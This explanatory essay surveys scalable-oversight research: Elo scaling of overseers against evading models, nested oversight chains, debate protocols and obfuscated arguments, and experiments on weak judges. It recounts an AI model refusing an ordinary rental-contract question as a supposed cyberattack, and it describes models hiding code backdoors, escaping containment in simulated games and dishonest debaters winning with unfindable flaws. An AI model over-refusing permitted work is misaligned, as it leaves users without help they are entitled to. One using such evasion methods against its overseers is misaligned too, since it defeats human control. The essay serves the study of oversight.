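In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how much a gap in ability between two models affects oversight, and whether small steps help. They had language models play four games in which one model oversees another that is trying to evade the oversight.

They rated skill with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. A model's general rating came from a public website where people compare the replies of two models and pick the better one. The researchers then used the results of the games to work out separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. If O is the overseer's rating at overseeing and E is the other model's rating at evading, the overseer's chance of winning is

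1 / (1 + 10^((E − O)/400)).

As models get generally stronger, their rating in a particular game tends to stay flat while they are very bad at it, then rise, then flatten again once they have mastered it. Engels and colleagues first checked this pattern on a version of Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, then fitted it to the four oversight games. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model's general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

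| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of the right answer while the other model argues for a wrong one | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group from what the players say | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that the other model has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain the other model in a simulated attempt to escape control | 9.4% |

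A player rated 400 points lower normally wins about 9.1% of the time. The overseer did barely better than that in Wargames and Backdoor Code, which suggests that its role gave it almost no advantage in those games. In debate, it won about half the time despite being much weaker overall, most likely because it was arguing for the truth and the stronger model had to use its extra ability to make up for having the worse case.

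This is encouraging for debate, but a method that fails 48% of the time is too unreliable to contain a dangerous system. All four success rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

Engels and colleagues also studied the chain directly, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Smaller steps are each safer, but the chain needs more of them, so beyond some point adding steps makes it less reliable.

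A simplified version of their model makes the trade-off easy to see. Suppose the overseer's role is worth 400 points, and skill in the game otherwise rises in line with general ability. If the total gap is G points and the chain has n equal steps, its chance of success is

[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − 400)/400))]^n.

| Steps | Gap of 400 points | Gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
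| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% |

For the wider gap, splitting it into four steps more than triples the chance of success, but the chain still fails two times in three. Without the 400-point advantage, splitting doesn't help. Two steps across a gap of 400 points succeed 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single step.

So the defenders are right that small steps can help, but only where the overseer already has a real advantage. The calculation is too pessimistic in treating any failed step as final, because developers who discover a failure can retrain the model, add a second overseer or stop. The sceptics are worried about failures that developers don't notice and so can't respond to.

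The games also differ from the real problem. The researchers prompted existing models rather than training them to oversee, so training might improve the overseers' success rates, but it might equally improve the models trying to evade them. Ratings based on which chatbot reply people prefer are also a rough guide to how well a model can hide a flaw in code.

### From present models to much stronger ones

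MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes a broader version of the sceptics' case. AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a person can, and MIRI doesn't rule out a system more capable than any human within a year or two. Yudkowsky objects that developers collect evidence from today's systems under conditions where they can survive a failure. If a method failed on a system capable of taking over, they couldn't try again.

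The optimistic reply is that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour will continue to behave well when it is scaled up. Irving remembers Dario Amodei, a co-author of the original debate proposal and now head of Anthropic, taking this view when the two argued about it in 2018 or 2019.

Irving was less confident, partly because of experiences like the one he later had with Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. His team had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. An obvious response is that Sparrow was weak by current standards, and that a more capable model would understand that the rule applies to poems too. Irving accepts that generalisation probably improves with ability, but doesn't think developers should rely on it as heavily as they do. A recent Claude model refused to help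 him with a question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the request for a cyberattack.

In his view, the evidence from debate has a similar weakness. People can argue for hours, with dozens or even hundreds of points and replies, while current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. A superintelligent system wouldn't have this problem. Experiments with debaters that lose accuracy so quickly may therefore provide little evidence about debates between models that stay accurate for longer.

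In the same interview, Irving responded to another argument for optimism, from Rohin Shah, a former colleague of his at DeepMind. Shah had suggested that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week, or a month at most. He argued that taking over the world wouldn't help a model within that time, so models won't learn to attempt it. Irving called this completely wrong, because a long plan can be made up of short parts. A model that can spend a week drawing up a plan, then carry out each part in less than a week, may be able to complete a project lasting years without ever having trained on one.

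Good behaviour in current models need not tell us much about later ones, and Hubinger's position illustrates this. He wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what an average person would, he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models, partly because people can mostly still check what models do, so developers haven't yet had to oversee systems smarter than themselves.

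Some defenders reply that the methods don't have to work forever. A commenter in the discussion of *Introducing Superalignment* wrote that there had never been good reason to expect amplification or debate to scale indefinitely. But the methods might keep working long enough to supervise models doing alignment research, and those models could then develop better ones.

This claim is more defensible than the original hope, and it requires much less of debate. But most of the difficulty now lies in the research. If the models produce a convincing but mistaken theory of alignment, people need to detect the mistake before they use the theory on a stronger system. That again requires them to judge reasoning above their level, though perhaps only slightly above it.

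### Confidence before training

Irving agrees with much of what the sceptics say about current evidence but disagrees about what can be done. Since nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system before it exists, he wants researchers to find other ways to "buy the future". One is to study the strongest models available, which the AI companies already do. Another is to design a small experiment around a problem that is likely to appear only in much stronger systems. The third is to describe such a system mathematically and work out whether a given training method would be safe for it.

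The mathematical option doesn't require a superintelligent model or a judge who can follow one. A theorist could assume that a model has many excellent rules of thumb, including some that nobody can explain, and ask whether it could still win a debate dishonestly. Proving that it couldn't would count in favour of the method before anyone trained the model, and proving the opposite would be a reason not to train it. This kind of work led to prover-estimator debate, a newer form of debate.

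Irving's new organisation, Resolution, exists largely to pursue this idea. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They argue that, before superintelligence is trained, the AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence that things will go well. They think most of the companies' methods are reactions to problems as they appear, with no explanation of when the methods will fail.

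They would like an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms. None exists for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to produce one. It aims to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change how developers train models so that the assumptions come closer to being true.

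A sceptic can fairly ask how useful a guarantee is if its assumptions are false. Resolution concedes that they may not strictly hold, and that even a formal proof about a toy model would need supporting experiments. The answer probably depends on which assumption fails. The conclusion may still hold if real training is just noisier than the theory allows, but if the theory assumes that training finds the best strategy and it doesn't, the guarantee may not apply to the model developers get. Resolution says that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, and experiments with trained debaters have only begun to test whether it can.

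Resolution also doesn't claim that any one line of work is likely to succeed. Irving lists six initial areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy, and the study of models' "personas", or clusters of related traits. If each independently had a one in ten chance of producing what Resolution needs, the chance of at least one success would be 47%. The real chances are unknown, and the outcomes are certainly not independent, since a lack of time could make all six fail. But the founders expect partial results to complement each other. For example, learning theory might reveal which moments in training most influence a model's behaviour, and scalable oversight might help developers decide what to do at those moments.

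The organisation hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. It would spend heavily on having AI systems do research. The founders aren't confident that this will work in time, even if the systems are not scheming against them, because some research mistakes are very hard to catch. They also want to stay outside the AI companies so that, if they find only obstacles, they can say so loudly.

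Christiano's position in November 2026 is no more reassuring. Patel summarises it as the view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If so, the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest while they are rapidly improving one another.

Christiano, who has recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also doubted that AI companies' risk assessment was mature enough for them to notice when things were starting to go wrong. This doubt is a problem for a plan that depends on trusting each model to help with the next, because people can only stop at an untrustworthy model if they notice that something is wrong.

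Much of this may depend on how much time is available. Irving suspects that the training methods that work will be slower than the ones that don't, perhaps two to ten times slower. Companies could accept that delay during a coordinated pause, but he thinks it would be hard in a race. Asked when to slow down, he answered "now", and added that a careful analysis would probably show that the right time had already passed.

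## Whether a false argument can win because nobody can find its flaw

Debate as first proposed works only if the honest side can find the faulty step in a false argument. In an obfuscated argument, nobody can find that step, including the person who built the argument.

### The physics debates

Researchers had recognized in theory that a false argument could win because nobody could find its flaw. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that this also came up when people debated each other. The debaters argued over physics problems, such as ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument but couldn't settle the question themselves.

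The dishonest debaters began with cruder tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to say something vague and decide later what it had meant. The researchers could counter this by bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement and had to answer questions about it.

They found no such rule against obfuscated arguments. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater with a false answer picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim is true and that it implies the answer.

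A logical example shows why this works so well. Suppose F is false, and A is a claim with even odds of being true. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "A implies F". The second assertion is false if A is true, because a true claim can't imply a false one, and the first is false if A is false. So exactly one of the two is false, but nobody knows which. Splitting both in the same way gives four assertions, then eight, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and any given one has a 99.9% chance of being true. An opponent who is certain that F is false can say only that one of them must be wrong.

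The judge can't simply believe an opponent who says an argument has a flaw that nobody can find, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long and correct argument. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Some had around 30 claims when they were less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask.

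The researchers thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and checking every claim seemed to be the only way to find the flaw. But they hadn't systematically shown these arguments to other experts, so it isn't clear how often a new opponent would have spotted the mistake. Amplification has the same weakness. If a question splits into subquestions that the model can't answer, people may be unable to tell the resulting tree from a good one without expanding every branch.

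### A factor that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims that 8,927 is prime. It isn't, because 79 × 113 = 8,927. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong.

Any composite number below 10,000 has a factor from 2 to 99. Alice therefore supports her claim that 8,927 is prime with ten smaller claims: it has no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 19, and so on up to 99. Only the claim about 70 to 79 is false, and Bob wins only if he disputes that one.

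Here Bob can try the possible divisors. But if the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, there is no known efficient way to find them, and he has to guess. If Alice splits the disputed range into ten parts each time, the chance that he is still following the part that contains the factor is one in ten after the first round and one in 100 after the second, and she can keep splitting for hundreds of rounds. When he guesses wrong, the debate ends at a true statement and Alice wins. Questioning her wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

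Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat a real debate. Bob could offer a proof that the primality test works, and might persuade the judge that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than the number's factors. If Alice then found no mistake in his argument, that would count for more than his failure to find one in hers. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest sides.

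### Writing the whole argument out

A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each could search the other's for mistakes. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops a method of this kind and proves what it can do. One debater, Alice, writes out every step in a form a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

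The debaters' work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant. For an argument of 10,000 steps, Bob might examine every step and the judge only one. Bob can find the flaw because each step is simple enough to assess by itself, provided he can predict how the judge would rule on it. The honest side then wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

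Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who disagree with each other. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate how likely a rater is to agree that the study is flawed, for example 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, several raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree it is flawed is close enough to 75%.

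Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the number of judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If K is 2, changing every rater's probabilities by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the conclusion by less than two points.

The method also stops Alice from picking convenient results for random steps. For each step, a copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each supply a number, and the random number is the fractional part of their sum. Neither debater can control the result as long as the other's number is random.

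Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the whole argument. For a change to a large program, Alice would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. A model may also have reasons that are short in its own terms but impossibly long when written in steps a person could follow. Human experts are in a similar position when they are rightly 90% sure of something but can't give a layperson a complete argument for it. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't help with such knowledge.

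### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the debaters again unpack only part of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and she has to show that those probabilities are wrong. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are", and on a number ρ (rho) that limits how sensitive the rule can be to mistakes. In the version of July 2026, a debate with d levels goes like this:

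1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives his probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A random draw that neither of them controls turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets 1/ρ^(d+1).
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
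5. A random draw picks one of these combinations, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. Alice gets (1/ρ^k) × s × (verdict − Bob's earlier probability).
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 3 to 5 with that as the current claim.
7. After d levels, Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and the judge decides the remaining claim. Alice gets s × (judge's verdict − Bob's probability).

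Here k counts down from d to 1, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Step 5 compares Bob's probabilities with each other. Suppose he gives a claim 20%, and his probabilities for the subclaims then imply 70%. If Alice said that 20% was too low, she gains 0.5/ρ^k on average. The judge's verdict matters only at the end. A fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence there, so Alice can't tailor it to the point in dispute.

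### Ten subclaims and one hidden flaw

In the earlier example of a number too large to factor, Alice says the number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives her answer a probability of 0, and she gets nothing in step 2.

Bob doesn't know which subclaim is false, so he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. That gives every subclaim a 90% probability of being true. Every draw from this distribution includes one false subclaim, so the verdict is always "not prime". This agrees with what Bob said before, and Alice again gets nothing.

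Alice now picks a range. Nine times out of ten it has no factor in it, and Bob's 90% is off by only 0.1. She then splits this range into ten smaller ones. The larger range had a 10% chance of containing the factor, so each smaller one has a 1% chance, and Bob gives 99% to each subclaim that a smaller range has no factor. When Alice picks a true subclaim, he is off by about 0.01.

Suppose the judge decides at this point, and Alice has said that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the subclaim is true and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case she has picked the range with the factor, and loses 0.99. On average she gets

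0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

In ordinary debate, Bob would have to pick the ranges, and the same argument would win Alice 99 debates out of 100. Here she can gain only if she has information about the factor's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. The proof constructs them by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations, then looking for a test Alice could run that distinguishes these probabilities from the true answers. It corrects the probabilities and repeats the search until no such test is left. Only a limited number of corrections are possible, so Bob doesn't need to be much larger than Alice.

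Nobody can actually run this procedure, because it uses the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds one. The bound on Bob's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. If n is the length of the question and η (eta) the error that developers can tolerate, the bound is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η².

With two subclaims per level, 2^(3q) is 64. With ten, it is about a billion.

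### The guarantees

Write V for Alice's total payoff. The result called completeness is about an honest Alice. Suppose she can answer every subclaim that comes up on all but a fraction γ (gamma) of questions, and her way of splitting them is stable, in a sense explained below, on all but a fraction γ too. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, her average payoff is

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

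Soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can gain. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob within the size limit who holds her average payoff over all questions to

E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

If Alice is right on 70% of questions, she can expect at most 70% of the honest payoff, plus η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can answer her subclaims, so instability can't make a dishonest Alice win. It can still make her lose when she is honest.

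The equilibrium in this game is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. She has to go first because the proof builds Bob to suit a particular Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in every such equilibrium,

P(Alice's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε.

This allows both players to fall slightly short of their best possible payoffs, by less than ε/ρ^(d+1), and requires Alice's arguments to be answerable and stable on all but that fraction of questions. If ε is 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time. The guarantee covers her average over many questions, so the judge can't use it to tell whether she is right about a particular one.

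### When two-thirds of the studies agree

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can change the verdict on the main claim only a little. More exactly, suppose Bob's probability of being wrong about each subclaim, taken by itself, is at most e. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every e, the combined verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρ × e.

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and 400 out of 600 do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on about 100 of the 400. His best strategy is to choose the 100 at random, so that he is wrong about each of the 400 with a probability of only 1/4. But he is wrong about the majority with a probability of 1, which is four times as high, so ρ = 4.

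Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are. Bob can choose one at random and call it false. He is wrong about any given subclaim with probability 1/10, but the verdict changes every time, so ρ = 10. With 100 subclaims, ρ would be 100.

Stability protects an honest Alice from a Bob who hides a large error by spreading it across subclaims. Suppose ρ = 4, there are three levels, and Alice's answer is right, but Bob gives it 40% instead of 100%, an error of 0.6. To stay consistent, he has to be off by at least 0.6/4 = 0.15 on some subclaim. Alice picks that one, and at the next two levels he has to be off by at least 0.0375 and then 0.0094. When the judge rules, Bob loses 0.0094, which is more than the 0.6/256 = 0.0023 he saved by doubting Alice's answer at the start.

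He could tell the truth sooner, but then his probabilities would contradict each other. If he did so at the first level, Alice would again gain 0.0094 (0.6/64). The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level so that giving up the lie early does not reduce his loss.

### A reward of 1/256

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest payoff is

1/ρ^(d+1) = 1/4⁴ = 1/256,

or about 0.004. The judge's verdict alone can be worth up to 1 to either player. Training therefore has to detect a small average difference among much larger individual rewards.

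If one Alice is always right and another is wrong on a tenth of the questions, the theorems guarantee a difference of at most 0.1/256, or about 0.0004, between their payoffs, and subtracting η reduces it further. So η has to be smaller than 0.0004, and the bound on Bob's size quadruples each time η is halved. For the 95% guarantee, both players have to be within 0.00004 of their best payoffs. Alice's arguments can fail to be answerable on at most one question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to failing to be stable. With ten levels instead of three, the honest payoff would be about 1/4,000,000.

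This still takes fewer debates than random search. If an argument had ten subclaims at each of three levels and a single flaw, Bob would find the flaw in one debate out of 1,000 by searching at random. Prover-estimator debate needs a number of debates proportional to ρ^d before developers get a useful signal, and ρ^d is 64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. Developers can also check whether training has succeeded by looking at Alice's average payoff, which will fall below the honest level if she is often wrong and Bob is playing well. None of this shows that training will reach such a finely balanced equilibrium.

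### The correction and its cost

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others), while the July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is by itself). Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error.

The difference matters when Bob's errors are correlated. In the factoring example, he says that exactly one of ten subclaims is false. Each has only a 10% chance of being false on its own, but if the other nine are true, the last must be false. A definition that requires every conditional probability to be nearly right doesn't cover this case. The corrected definition does, which makes it harder for an argument to count as stable. It has to cover such cases because Alice challenges one subclaim at a time, and Bob can be nearly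 right about each one while being completely wrong about the whole argument.

As a result, some true arguments lose. A long mathematical proof is the clearest example, since one bad step ruins it. Bob can give each step a slightly reduced probability and conclude that the proof probably fails, and Alice can't expose a large error at any single step. He would say the same about a false proof with a hidden mistake. The protocol can't tell the two proofs apart, so it rejects both.

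Alice needs only one stable way to support her answer. For software, she might provide many overlapping tests so that no single test decides whether the code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the parts that depend on uncertain evidence. That would cover many cases, but Alice may still know that an answer is right but have only fragile arguments for it.

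### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob works out how sensitive her argument is. If the sensitivity exceeds the agreed limit ρ, she loses immediately. Otherwise he draws a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and they continue from that subclaim until the judge decides.

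Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most of them don't. At least 17 of the 66 must not support it, so if Bob checks one at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If she says that only 50 support it, a single miscounted paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol rules out arguments like the second one.

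Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, and doesn't need an opinion about any of them. With d levels, he catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 for ρ = 4 and d = 3. Running the debate 293 times raises this minimum to 99%. By comparison, a complete tree with three levels and 99 subclaims per claim would have 970,299 claims at the bottom.

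The guarantee applies to each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking the judge questions can do fundamentally better. An argument that needs all of its steps to be right therefore still takes a lot of work to check, however researchers design the debate.

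These results assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of getting each final claim wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. Developers could look at how often Alice loses instead of whether she ever loses, but an honest Alice's 1% loss rate is not far from the 1.6% that the theorem guarantees for a dishonest Alice.

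### One model and a list of checks

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They instead use a single model and random spot checks. If a conclusion would survive mistakes in 10% of the underlying judgements, a false conclusion requires more mistakes than that, and 44 random checks will find at least one of them 99% of the time. The model has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so that it can't change them. This method depends on robustness too, because if one wrong judgement could change the conclusion, the verifier would have to check them all.

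Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to a person reviewing one model's answer, and allow for the person's mistakes. Their example is a conference schedule that the model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as never scheduling a speaker in two places at once. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

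A persuasive explanation doesn't count towards acceptance. Only passed checks do, and a single failed check means rejection, as does running out of rounds. Let u be the highest probability with which a false claim could pass a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c × (1 − u).

The person keeps a running product of these probabilities and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen limit, such as 5%. With that limit, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however the model answers. A true claim has to survive every round, so its chance of being accepted is at least the product of the probabilities that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

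Suppose the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, and the organiser does 98% of checks correctly. A random check passes with a probability of up to 95.1%, so the organiser needs 60 checks to reach the 5% limit, three times the number of requirements. Even if the model always answers well, a correct schedule is then guaranteed only a 30% chance of getting through. Checking each requirement once would be far better. Random checks are no more useful here than Bob's guesses were in the factoring example, because a single flaw is just as hard to find by chance.

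Random checks work much better when one flaw affects many possible checks. To test whether a large matrix is the product of two others, a person can multiply it by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply the same column by the other two matrices in turn, and compare the results. This test exposes a mistake anywhere in the product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Doing the whole multiplication once would take the same total effort but could let through a wrong product 6.2% of the time, because people make mistakes in long calculations.

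These figures are based on assumptions about how demanding each check is, not on measurements of people. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another's answers to difficult science and general knowledge questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. The protocol's guarantee doesn't apply to a model's questions unless their chance of exposing a false claim is known.

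## Whether weaker judges decide better after hearing a debate

Proofs about debate assume a judge who rules correctly once the argument has narrowed to a small point. To test real judges, researchers prompt existing models to debate, without training them for it, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. These trials can't show whether training would make the debaters honest, but if judges decide no better after hearing a debate, their verdicts are a poor source of rewards for training.

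### What to compare a debate with

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

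Consultancy is easy to beat when experimenters choose which answer the consultant defends, because the consultant is then wrong half the time. A judge who believes everything it says will be right only 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses the answer. If it would get 75% of the questions right by itself, the same judge will be right 75% of the time, so a debate has to do better than that to be worth using. Researchers also measure how well the judge does without help.

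Debate experiments resemble oversight only if the judge is at a disadvantage. The simplest way to arrange this is to let the debaters read a text that the judge can't, which is called information asymmetry. The debaters may quote from the text, and software marks genuine quotations.

### Questions about a story the judge can't read

Most of the early trials used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that two 2022 studies with human debaters and judges found no significant improvement from debates of one or two turns.

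Michael and colleagues let the debates run longer and recruited better debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judges' accuracy started near 50%, since they hadn't read the story and couldn't guess what happened in it. It rose to 84% after debates and 74% after consultancies. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of those after a consultancy, the consultant had obscured the evidence. Judges should therefore become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, and less accurate as consultants do. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were equally accurate with both methods.

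Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction about skill in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. With the strongest debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% alone. The figures for human judges were 88%, 78% and 60%.

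An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, much higher than one that only heard two models quote from it. Some of the gain from debate in these trials may have come from the debaters finding the relevant passage, which a good search tool might also have done.

### When the judge can see everything

A very capable model will have advantages over people beyond having read a document they haven't. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study therefore used nine tasks, only three of which involved a text hidden from the judge. The others covered areas such as mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

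Judges did better after a debate than after assigned consultancy in every comparison. When the questions were about a text hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better after a debate than alone. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when the debaters were copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer questions directly but give them little practice at judging arguments.

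In open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to argue for, judges believed it about as readily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. On tasks without a hidden text, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

On harder questions, weaker judges can do no better than guessing after a debate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges were right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if they had picked between the two answers at random. When the researchers told the models to look for the exact point they disagreed on and let either change its mind,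 the judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%.

This can work even if the judge gets no better. Suppose the models end up agreeing on the right answer in 45% of cases and on a wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in the other 35%. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on, and tosses a coin otherwise, is right 62.5% of the time. Because the judge decides only the cases where the models disagree, the result depends more on the models' honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models cooperate, and say that a dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate. But a debater has a reason to object to a falsehood, which two models that are trying to agree may lack.

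### A critic that the judge can check

The best account of when debate helps is Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and hid nothing from the judge. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

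The researchers scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores, so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the verdicts to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked anything itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judges who checked, consultancy | Judges who checked, debate |
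|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

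The judge also has to test what the critic says. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the same experiments, Elasky and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program refused a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found that they worked, and approved the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. The judge worked out that three nodes need a sum of at least 5, saw that the program would accept an impossible request, and rejected the program.

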